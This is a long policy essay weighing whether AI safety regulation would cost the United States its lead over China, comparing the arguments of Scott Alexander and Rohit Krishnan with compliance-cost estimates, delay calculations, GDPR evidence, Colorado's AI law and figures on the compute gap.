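# Whether safety regulation helps or hurts the regulated side in an AI race

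## The dispute and its terms

Safety regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means requirements intended to lower the risk of severe harm from advanced AI systems. These include testing, disclosure, audits, security standards and, at the strictest, a pause in development. A legislature may impose the rules, or a developer may adopt its own. In the United States, the standing argument against such rules is that they would make the country lose an AI race with China. According to this argument, the rules would slow American developers while Chinese developers carried on, and whoever builds the most powerful systems first will gain a lasting military and economic advantage. Defenders of the rules mostly answer that the slowdown is tiny. Some add that nobody can yet tell whether the rules would hurt or help the United States against China.

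The argument that regulation would help China win the AI race is older than the laws it is now used against. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Mark Zuckerberg used a version of it before the Senate in 2018, when he warned that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese firms pull ahead. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In 2024 his firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer's main funder is a foundation that works on catastrophic risks, so it has a stake in the dispute, but the statements are on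 the public record.

The best-known proponent of this view in Congress is Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. When he announced a hearing in May 2025, he called for the country to outrace China and not "saddle AI developers with European style regulations", as Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote him in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. Technology lobbyists made the same argument that year for a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1, but in December President Trump signed an executive order that limits the states' power to regulate AI, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta" de la IA*. In June 2026 David Sacks, Trump's former AI "czar", warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead, which he put at six to nine months, as Moriarty (2026) reported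 in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice". According to his *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), it rests on three assumptions: that a lead won by speed will last, that dropping the rules increases speed, and that the speed does more for national security than the safeguards would have done. He rejects all three. Whether or not he is right, the argument requires all of them, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

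On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay urging slower development of AI capabilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trump refused, telling reporters the next day that the United States was ahead and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", a remark quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

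Sacks instead told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. In a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints, he wrote that the two companies hold a duopoly at the frontier and need nobody's permission. This is hard to reconcile with his warning in June. If delay erodes America's lead, a voluntary delay erodes it as much as a legally required one of the same length. A company can end a voluntary pause more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, and he may have had that difference in mind. He also wrote that China was very unlikely to join a global agreement. But most of the post is about cartels and regulatory capture, and those complaints don't depend on competition with China.

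Republicans also disagree among themselves. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said that Congress could set guardrails "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead" (Reuters, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that his talks with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled by the end of the month. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026). Yet *Trump: Xi und ich sind für moderate KI-Regulierung* (Shakil, Martinez and Rozen, 2026) reports that he told Fox News the same day that he and Xi Jinping both favoured some regulation on safety grounds. Democrats had by then won both houses of Congress,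 but Lau, Frame and colleagues think it is still unclear what they will do about AI (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Alexander's thesis and Krishnan's reply

Scott Alexander, a blogger who sides with the AI safety movement, published *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025. He accepts the race as given and concludes that the effect of safety rules on it is "so small that even the sign is uncertain", meaning that the rules could help or hurt America.

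He argues that safety regulation would have little effect on the American lead. He estimates that the United States has about ten times China's computing power, and that current and likely safety laws would add one or two percent to the cost of training a model, which would leave that advantage almost unchanged. He also lists ways in which the rules might help the United States. Security measures that contain an AI system also keep out Chinese spies, and devices that report a chip's location would make chips harder to smuggle. If the United States took safety seriously, people in China who argue for caution might have more influence. A small rule now might also prevent an accident that would frighten the government into passing much heavier rules.

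Alexander's thesis covers only the safety rules that legislators had passed or were seriously discussing in 2025. He allows that later rules might be strong enough to slow American AI substantially, perhaps at about the time China solves its chip shortage, which he expects in the 2030s.

Rohit Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agrees with most of Alexander's points but disagrees with the conclusion, which he thinks holds only in "a particular slice" of the possible futures. He says five things could vary: how fast AI takes off, how hard it is to align (make it pursue what its makers intend), how many firms share the leading capabilities, how much regulation slows work, and how long China needs to catch up. If each has four coarse settings, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible futures.

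He draws a decision tree to show how the answer changes between them. It starts with recursive self-improvement, the possibility that AI systems will build better AI systems in a loop. If that happens while China is close behind, every month matters, and rules that meaningfully slow American developers are a "Disaster!". If it happens while America has a durable advantage, a six-month delay might be fine. Without such a loop, the outcome depends on whether better models or wider use decides the contest, and then on whether the rules hinder use.

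The number of worlds proves little, because a small share of them can hold most of the probability. Krishnan had the language model Claude fill in the probabilities and does not vouch for them. His objection to the cost estimate is stronger. He argues that compliance slows decisions and deters recruits, and that these indirect costs are much larger than the direct ones. If so, Alexander can no longer rely on the cost being small. Otherwise the two disagree less than their titles suggest. Krishnan thinks that sensible safety work can help in the futures he finds most likely, and he wants people to argue about particular rules instead of regulation in general.

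### Races, leads and layers

"The AI race" can mean a contest between firms or a contest between states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for customers, staff and the best model, while the United States and China compete for power. If Anthropic alone adds a month of testing, it loses a month to OpenAI. If Congress orders the same month for every American developer, the American firms stay in roughly the same order, but all of them lose a month to China. The federal rule binds every American developer and no Chinese ones, so it is mutual among the American firms but one-sided between the two countries. In September 2026 Sacks was talking about firms and Trump about states, which partly explains how one could say "go ahead" while the other said no.

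In either contest, the leader is the competitor with the most capable AI, and the follower is the one behind it. The lead is the distance between them, measured in compute (the chips and running time needed to train and operate AI models), capability or months. These units convert only roughly. Alexander, for example, equates ten times the compute with one to two years. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Part of the follower's progress comes from the leader's work, through publication, imitation, staff who change employers, and theft. This is called diffusion, and when there is a lot of it, slowing the leader also slows the follower.

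Alexander divides the contest between states into three layers. The bottom layer is compute, meaning chips and data centres. The middle layer is models, where companies use that compute to build general AI models such as GPT or Claude. The top layer is applications, the use of those models in businesses, government and weapons. He puts America far ahead on compute and ahead on models, because a model's quality depends mostly on the compute that went into it. China's best chance is in applications, where its strength in manufacturing counts. He describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", which accepts models a year or two behind the American ones and tries to win by putting them into more factories, robots and drones.

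Some evidence supports that reading. China's AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, does not mention superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. Krishnan does not think one can rely on this. Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence, and Beijing has a record of redirecting capital quickly when it sees a strategic opportunity.

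The layers matter because laws affect them unevenly. A 2024 Colorado law requires institutions that use AI to make decisions, including schools and hospitals, to assess it every year for algorithmic discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. This burdens the application layer, including small businesses and charities that have no compliance department. Alexander thinks such laws threaten America's position more than anything the safety movement has proposed, because safety laws apply to a handful of very large companies on the model layer. Krishnan sees the Colorado law as a warning that regulation spreads beyond one layer.

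Some critics reject the idea that AI competition is a race. Arbel and Tokson, both law professors, argue that a race has a finish line and AI competition has none. Weapons and software spread, so an advantage is temporary, and the only way to win for good would be to use it to conquer or permanently disable the other side. They add that a fast leader helps the follower advance. OpenAI showed with its o1 model in September 2024 that a new kind of "reasoning" model worked, and DeepSeek released its own four months later. Alexander made a related point in an earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, where he argued that it hardly matters who "won" electricity or the automobile, since every developed country now has both. He made an exception for very fast recursive self-improvement, in which a six-month gap could become unbridgeable overnight. Arbel and Tokson consider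 that case too, but doubt that the returns would be steep enough to make a lead last. The objection seriously weakens the idea that America could lose once and for all. But Arbel and Tokson themselves say that an American lead is worth having, so the smaller question of how a safety rule affects that lead remains.

### What the safety laws require

The American laws at the centre of the dispute are milder than the dispute suggests. Alexander describes California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act together with a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, because all three cover much the same ground. The largest developers must disclose their model specification, the document that sets out what their models may and may not do. They must also have and disclose a safety policy, and may not retaliate against employees who report violations of it. They must evaluate whether their models could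 hack critical infrastructure, create biological weapons or cause mass casualties in some other way. If they find that a model could, or if something similar happens during a test, they must tell the government. SB 53 also requires them to report how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft and tampering. None of these requirements imposes a waiting period or lets an official halt a training run.

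The European Union's AI Act of 2024 imposes broader duties on providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. If a model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it adversarially, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. These duties apply to any company that puts a model on the European market, so American and Chinese developers selling there face the same rules.

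Bills in Congress range much more widely. The Frontier Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July 2026, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley wants companies to pay for the damage that their recklessly designed AI agents cause, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports. A cost estimate for disclosure and testing can't be applied to a suspension or a ban. Alexander is referring to rules like SB 53 when he calls the effect of safety regulation small, so an opponent who is thinking of a ban like Sanders's can reject his conclusion without disputing any of his figures.

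### Five things a rule can change

Thune talks about staying ahead and Trump about winning, while Krishnan asks what winning would be worth. These are different quantities, and a safety rule may raise some and lower others. It can change the speed of the developer it binds, that developer's lead over the follower, and its chance of being first to reach some decisive level of capability. It can also change the chance of catastrophe, meaning a disaster caused by AI that harms every competitor, including the loss of human control over an AI system. Finally, it can change the overall value of the outcome, which depends on who arrives first, whether a catastrophe happens, and how much one cares about each.

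Suppose a rule requires the leader to spend an extra month testing before it takes the decisive step. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the five differ.

| What the rule affects | Without the extra month | With the extra month | Change for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed: time until the leader arrives | 24 months | 25 months | Worse |
| Lead over the follower | 6 months | 5.5 months | Slightly worse |
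| Chance that the leader arrives first | 95% | 93% | Slightly worse |
| Chance of catastrophe | 10% | 8% | Better |
| Overall value, from 0 to 100 | 87.3 | 88.1 | Slightly better |

The tests delay the leader by a month. The follower copies some of the leader's work, so it is delayed by half a month, and the lead shrinks by only half a month. Most of the lead remains, so the leader's chance of arriving first barely changes. The tests also reveal a few faults that would have ended in disaster.

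For the last row, let a safe win by the leader count 100, a safe win by the follower 40 and a catastrophe 0. If *p* is the leader's chance of arriving first and *c* the chance of catastrophe, which for simplicity is the same whoever wins, then the value is

(1 − *c*) × (100*p* + 40(1 − *p*)).

The result is 0.90 × 97 = 87.3 without the extra month and 0.92 × 95.8 = 88.1 with it. The rule slows the leader, narrows its lead and lowers its chance of winning, but it is still worth having because the result is higher.

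Small changes in the assumptions reverse that result. If the tests are poor and cut the chance of catastrophe only to 9.5 percent, the value falls to 86.7 and the rule does harm. The break-even point is a little under 9 percent. Someone who thinks a safe win by the follower is no better than a catastrophe would score it 0 instead of 40. The two totals are then 85.5 and 85.6, so the rule makes almost no difference. Two people can therefore agree on how the rule would affect the race but disagree about whether to pass it, because one of them fears a Chinese victory more.

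The other rows can change sign too. Suppose the rule also tightens security and prevents a theft that would have saved the follower three months. Copying aside, the leader would then arrive one month late and the follower three months late, so the lead would grow from six months to eight even though the leader had slowed down. The chance of catastrophe could also rise, for instance if the follower sees an opportunity and drops its own tests to take it.

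Alexander lists four ways in which rules might help, and they belong to different rows of the table. Better security and chip tracking would protect the lead. Encouragement for cautious people in China would mostly affect the chance of catastrophe. A small rule that prevents an accident, and so forestalls a bigger rule, would protect the developer's later speed. Alexander's stated conclusion concerns only the lead. He says it is too early to know whether safety rules would slow America down or speed it up relative to China. Krishnan's last point is about value. He writes that in a world of merely useful AI, losing means ending up like Europe, which is "not that bad", whereas in a world of godlike AI, losing is forever.

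### Small, zero on average, and unknown in sign

"So small that even the sign is uncertain" combines three ideas that need to be separated. An effect is small if it is too slight to make a difference, but its sign can still be obvious. For example, a form that takes an afternoon to fill in slows a developer down slightly. An effect is zero on average if the possible gains and losses cancel out. A rule that is equally likely to add three months to the lead or take three months away has an average effect of zero, even though neither change is small. The sign is unknown if the evidence does not settle whether the average is above or below zero. A good study could reduce that uncertainty without changing the rule's effect.

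A small direct loss of lead can leave the sign of a rule's net effect unknown, but only if an uncertain benefit could outweigh it. If a rule directly takes one week off the regulated side's lead and its security benefit is worth between zero and four weeks, the net effect could be anything from a loss of one week to a gain of three. If the direct loss were three months, the same benefit could not make up for it, and the net effect would be plainly negative. Alexander's argument therefore needs the direct loss to be small, but not the net effect, and in this example the possible gain is three times the direct loss. Krishnan's reply bears on this step because if hidden losses turn the week into three months, nothing on Alexander's list may be large enough to offset them.

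Someone can call the sign of a rule's effect uncertain and still think the rule is 70 percent likely to widen the American lead. Decision theory addresses what a legislature should do in that position. Opponents make a much more definite claim when they say that safety rules will make America lose to China. They are claiming that the rules lower America's chance of arriving first, and by enough to change who wins. Showing that a rule slows developers or raises their costs does not establish that.

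## How much a safety rule slows the developer it binds

A safety rule takes money and staff time, but the delay is what matters in a race. In his Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander calculates the cost and its effect on America's compute advantage. He does not convert the result into days of delay, although one of his figures makes that possible.

### From dollars to days

Alexander first estimates the cost of testing. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already check publicly available models for dangerous abilities. He guesses that they spend $5 million and $15 million a year, and he rounds the total up to $25 million because large companies pay higher salaries. In late 2025, he expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train. By these estimates, testing would add at most 0.1% to the cost of training.

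Employees of AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, personnel and delay, which the cost of testing does not include. They suggested a figure of 1 percent of training costs, ten times his own estimate. He adds "maybe another 1%" for what safety advocates would ask for next, chiefly third-party audits and location checks on chips, which brings the total to 2 percent. A developer on a fixed budget could then afford only about 98 percent of the compute it had planned to use, so a tenfold compute advantage over China would shrink to about 9.8-fold.

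His rate of one to two years for tenfold compute turns this into time. If every tenfold increase takes the same time *T*, a rule that raises costs by a fraction *c* sets the developer back by

*T* × log₁₀(1 + *c*).

For *c* = 0.02, the logarithm is 0.0086. Multiplying it by 365 days gives 3.1 days, and multiplying it by 730 days gives 6.3 days. Other values of *c* convert the same way.

| Added cost | What remains of a tenfold advantage | Delay if tenfold compute is worth one year | Delay if it is worth two years |
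|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (testing bill alone) | 9.99 | 4 hours | 8 hours |
| 1% (with the staff's allowance for friction) | 9.90 | 1.6 days | 3.2 days |
| 2% (with audits and chip location) | 9.80 | 3.1 days | 6.3 days |
| 10% | 9.09 | 15 days | 30 days |
| Ten rules at 10% each, compounding | 3.86 | 5 months | 10 months |

The last two rows reflect Alexander's own worry that he might be wrong by a factor of ten and that there might be ten such rules. One rule at 10 percent would cause a delay of two to four weeks. Ten of them would cause a delay about as long as the lead that Sacks claimed for the United States in June 2026. Alexander answers that chip exports matter far more, but he does not deny that burdens of this size could change the outcome of a close race.

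Alexander's least certain figure is the cost of the training run. *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million and Google's Gemini at $191 million, and cited a forecast of $1 billion by 2027. If a leading model costs $1 billion to train, Alexander's $25 million is 2.5 percent of the cost, and the delay is four to eight days instead of four to eight hours. If friction multiplies the $25 million by ten, as the laboratory staff suggested, the delay is five to ten weeks.

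That is probably too pessimistic, because one testing team can check several models in a year, and a country's position depends on everything its companies spend on compute, not just on a single training run. Alexander notes that firms like Google and Microsoft spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. $25 million for each of a handful of developers is well under 0.1 percent of that. The laboratory staff also gave their 1 percent as a share of training costs, so that percentage need not rise when the training run gets cheaper.

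The formula also assumes that the developer pays for compliance by buying less compute. A company with enough money can pay for both and lose only the time its staff spend on compliance. As a rough check, if a 2 percent burden lengthened a one-year development cycle by 2 percent, the model would arrive about a week late, which is close to the delay estimated from reduced compute.

### Other estimates of the direct cost

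Wilson estimated that a high-quality set of tests before release would cost about $235,000, or 0.12 percent of Gemini's training cost and 0.3 percent of GPT-4's. She worked for the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted such tests to be compulsory. The group's own report, *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race*, puts the cost below 0.5 percent, but that is hardly an independent estimate. Wilson's percentages are close to Alexander's even though her testing cost is about a hundred times smaller than his, because her training runs are also more than a hundred times cheaper.

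The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that compliance would cost 0.07 to 1.34 percent of the total investment in a model, for models that take between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ calculations to train. By the formula above, the top of that range equals a delay of two to four days. The estimate is based on a draft by the European Parliament, which The Future Society considered the most heavy-handed version then under discussion. It does not cover the Act that the EU finally passed. The Future Society also used the result to recommend stricter rules, so it had a reason to favor a low estimate.

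A low estimate of compliance costs is more credible when it comes from a critic of regulation. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a frontier developer would need 1,070 to 2,810 hours to comply with New York's RAISE Act in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. Even at $500 an hour, a deliberately high rate assumed here, the first year would cost at most about $1.4 million. That is 0.14 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run and about 0.006 percent of a $25 billion one.

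The method behind those hours is weak. The author asked several language models to read the bill and estimate the work. In an earlier test on other rules, the models' estimates were often close to official ones, though their running costs were higher. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, which reports that test, calls compliance estimates in general "notoriously unreliable" and warns that AI laws could cost billions of dollars across the economy. The estimate also predates New York's 2026 amendments to the Act. Still, the author was looking for reasons to oppose the law, and the estimate came to about one full-time employee's work.

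Official cost figures can mislead, because many of them don't measure what a rule costs the companies that build general models. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers the bill's cost to the state, including an "unknown but potentially significant" sum to enforce whistleblower protections. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated that bringing one system into compliance with the EU AI Act would cost about $600,000, and $100,000 a year afterwards, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. But that estimate is for "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines by their use in areas such as hiring or credit. It doesn't cover the duties of companies that build general models.

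The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents large technology firms, said that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers", according to IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions* (2025). That complaint can't be checked without figures for both the burden and the code's benefits.

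These estimates all measure the cost of what a law requires, but its effect on the race depends on how much it adds to what developers would have done anyway. For the American laws, that addition looks small. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, finds that the most ambitious state bills failed and that the more modest ones that became law mirror industry practice. A developer can meet the RAISE Act's information requirement by putting the information in its system card or model card, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Large developers already publish these documents with their models. Krishnan also grants that the major laboratories spend enormous sums on testing and monitoring.

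A safety law that doesn't slow developers because they all already comply also prevents little harm, at least at first. Its main value comes later, when a developer under pressure from a rival wants to drop its tests and the law requires it to keep them. The law then does slow that developer, so an estimate of the delay made before the pressure arose will be too low.

### Friction inside the company

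Krishnan objects in Strange Loop Canon that nobody can separate safety work from the rest of a company's work. Hiring evaluators is cheap, but engineers must then coordinate with them, and the company tries fewer ideas each month. He points to Facebook, where about 2,000 of 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, work in the legal department. He thinks they slow the business by far more than 2.5 percent.

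The example is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much lawyers slow Facebook down. They also handle contracts, lawsuits and acquisitions, and we can't compare Facebook with a version of itself that has no lawyers. Krishnan says they presumably prevent enough trouble to justify the slowdown, since Facebook employs them. The laboratory staff who spoke to Alexander were also thinking of friction, which is why their figure was ten times his, so the disagreement is about whether ten times is enough.

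To delay a developer by a month, a rule must raise the effective cost of training by about 10 percent if tenfold compute is worth two years, or by about 21 percent if it is worth one. If testing adds 0.1 percent to the cost of training, friction would have to be one hundred to two hundred times that direct cost. That would be extraordinary for a law that requires a few documents and some tests, but less so for a law that gives officials a say in each training decision.

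A rule can delay a developer without costing it money, as when the developer must wait 30 days for a free permit. How much the delay matters depends on whether work can continue during the wait. If evaluators test a model while it is still in training, the tests use staff and compute but need not postpone anything. If the developer has to finish the tests before release, customers wait, but the developer's researchers can use the model and start on the next one. A delay in public release need not hold back the armed forces either. Wilson points out that security agencies can get access to models through private partnerships before the public does.

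How much a waiting period before release slows a developer depends on whether its work on each model has to wait for the previous release. Suppose the wait is 30 days and a developer releases four models in succession. If work on each model proceeds regardless of the last one's release, every model comes out a month late. If each model depends on revenue or user data from the last, the delays add up, and the fourth model comes out four months late. Krishnan is right that speed of iteration matters, and it matters most in this second case. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires such a wait.

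The deadlines in the EU's code apply to incident reports. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death caused by its model. Meeting these deadlines would take engineers and lawyers away from other work during a crisis, but it wouldn't stop the training of a model. The code itself says that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

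Krishnan also worries about recruitment, because he doubts that the brilliant 22-year-olds whom the laboratories want to hire would welcome more compliance work. In the thread under the Strange Loop Canon essay, a reader who knows many AI researchers replied that most of them want development to go ahead with some care, and that many have moved to Anthropic from less cautious employers. A response to that reader said that most people still won't want to do large amounts of compliance work. Another reply said that current compliance work on frontier models is mostly applied research on evaluations, which people are generally happy to do. The evidence on both sides is anecdotal. But a federal rule would at least give recruits no reason to prefer one American laboratory to another, and they would have to leave the country or the field to escape it.

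Krishnan worries that present proposals could grow into rules that would turn the United States into "the Brussels of AI", but he writes that most of them don't yet seem to have that effect.

### Whether rules accumulate

He calls this growth a regulatory ratchet. He says financial regulation after the 2008 crisis and aviation security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 both began with common-sense guardrails and kept expanding. Separate laws can also add to the burden without any one of them expanding. He lists a Washington State law on deepfakes, a California law on disclosing training data and a Utah law that makes chatbots identify themselves as AI. Each requires its own compliance work, and a company that sells everywhere has to do all of it.

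American AI law since 2024 partly contradicts him, because two states have loosened their rules. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The legislature then rewrote it to align with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A developer that has prepared for one state should therefore need little extra work to comply with the other's law. Colorado repealed its AI law before it took effect and passed a narrower one.

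Two years without a disaster are a poor test, however. Both of the ratchets described above started with a catastrophe, and Alexander expects governments to overreact after one too. The EU Act also contains a ratchet that needs no new vote. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The drafters of the EU code expected its safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers at a time. Interface, a European think tank, found that about 33 models already exceeded the threshold. The two figures don't directly conflict, because one is for providers and the other is for models. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover smaller and smaller companies unless officials raise it, and those companies can't spread the cost over billions of dollars.

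### What happened to apps and investment under the GDPR

Economists have measured similar indirect effects of privacy regulation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations handle personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the regulation led about a third of the available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Neither effect would show up in a total of the legal fees paid for the surviving apps.

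After the GDPR took effect, European technology start-ups also did fewer deals and raised less money relative to American ones, according to Jia, Jin and Wagman's *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (2021). This comparison is more relevant to an AI race than compliance costs are, because it measures how one side fared against the other. The study covers only the short run.

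So Krishnan has good evidence that a rule's indirect costs can exceed its direct ones. How far this applies to AI depends on whom the rule binds. The GDPR covers nearly every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, including a lone programmer with a free app, who may quit rather than pay a few thousand euros for legal advice. OpenAI won't stop building frontier models over a bill of $25 million, and any would-be rival that can afford the training run can also afford the tests. The app study is therefore weak evidence about the handful of companies that SB 53 covers. It is much better evidence of what would happen if similar duties reached small developers, or the businesses that use their models.

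The finding on investment may apply a little better to frontier developers, whose investors might hold back if they can't tell what a future rule will require or how much liability it will create. But the venture study covered young firms seeking funding, and the leading AI developers have much better access to capital.

### Why a rule on every user is different: the Colorado case

Alexander cites the Colorado AI Act of 2024 as a law that could do real damage. Its yearly assessments never became binding, because the governor signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May 2026, before the act was due to take effect on 30 June. The new act does not require annual impact assessments or a risk management programme, and it imposes no general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026).

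The replacement still applies to organisations that use the systems. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it covers technology that materially influences decisions about a person's education, job, housing, credit, insurance, health care or essential government services. These organisations must tell people about the system. If a decision goes against someone, they must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can ask them to correct wrong data and have a human review the decision. Suppliers must document each system's intended uses and known limitations.

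The cost of these duties grows with use. A Colorado lender must be ready to explain and review every refusal its software influences, whereas a frontier developer tests a model once or a few times, however many people use it. The lender can decline a human review that would not be commercially reasonable, but must support that judgement with specific evidence, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) adds that the new act has no exemption for small businesses and allows fines of up to $20,000 per violation. Narrower duties can therefore still burden people without a compliance department.

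The German estimate for high-risk systems gives an idea of the scale, although Colorado's duties differ from the European ones. For a company that spends $25 billion on a training run, $600,000 is negligible. But the same sum for each of 42,000 systems in hospitals, banks and personnel departments comes to about as much as the training run. That spending would not delay the next GPT, but it would slow the adoption of AI across the economy, which is where Alexander thinks China has its best chance.

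Nobody can yet observe the Colorado act's effect, because its duties don't begin until 1 January 2027. The state's Department of Law adopted the detailed rules on 19 November 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the act in federal court, and a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing it until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). xAI has 28 days from the rules' adoption to file it, and may decide not to.

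Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that Colorado never published a quantitative analysis of what the rules would cost businesses. He also says that parts of the October draft went beyond the statute. The Chamber represents the businesses that would pay, but if it is right about the draft, officials can add duties while writing the rules, even after a legislature has cut them back. That would be a small ratchet of the kind Krishnan fears.

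### From disclosure to a full halt

The estimates for mild rules cannot be scaled up to estimate the effect of a halt, because a disclosure rule costs a developer a little money, while a halt takes time directly. The time lost may be shorter or longer than the halt itself. A company barred from training models can still build data centres and plan experiments, so it may recover some of the time when training resumes. But it may also lose staff and need weeks to restart.

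The delays in the table apply to the developer's own work. How much each delay shortens the developer's lead depends on how much the follower gains from copying the developer.

| Measure | Plausible delay | Basis | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety policies and model information | Less than a day | AEI's hours for the RAISE Act | Weak on the exact figure, since language models produced it; better on the order of magnitude |
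| Tests for dangerous abilities during development | A few hours to about three days; up to ten weeks on the most pessimistic figures above | Astral Codex Ten's budget guesses and remarks by laboratory staff | Fair for the direct bill, weak for friction |
| Third-party audits and chip location checks | Another two to three days | Alexander's allowance of 1% | Weak; a guess about rules not yet written |
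| A heavy package that adds 10% to training costs | Two to four weeks | Conversion of an assumed cost | Hypothetical |
| A fixed waiting period before release | The length of the wait for customers; anything from nothing to several months for later models | The terms of the rule | Good for the first release, poor for the models after it |
| Duties on every business that uses AI | Little or none for model developers; slower adoption elsewhere | The GDPR studies | Good for apps and start-ups, indirect for AI |
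| A suspension order or a full halt | Roughly the length of the halt | The terms of the order | Good on the direct loss of time, poor on how long a halt would last and how fast work would recover |

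## How large the lead is and how much delay it can absorb

A six-day delay matters far more to a developer that is two weeks ahead than to one that is two years ahead. Alexander estimated that the United States had ten times China's compute, which he equated with a lead of one to two years. A year later, the United States still has between seven and sixteen times China's compute, depending on what one counts, but the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about four to nine months.

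### The lead in compute

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China had 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. The gap is wider in later counts. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of findings by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China (including the chips China makes itself), a ratio of about seven to one.

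Chinese companies can rent capacity abroad, so a chip's location doesn't show who uses it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips by owner instead. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70 percent, about fourteen times as much. This count leaves out rented capacity and smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that by then smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a third of the country's compute, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding smuggled chips at the central estimate lowers the ratio to about nine to one. The highest current figure, roughly sixteen to one, comes from 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, whose author favours slowing AI down if safety requires it.

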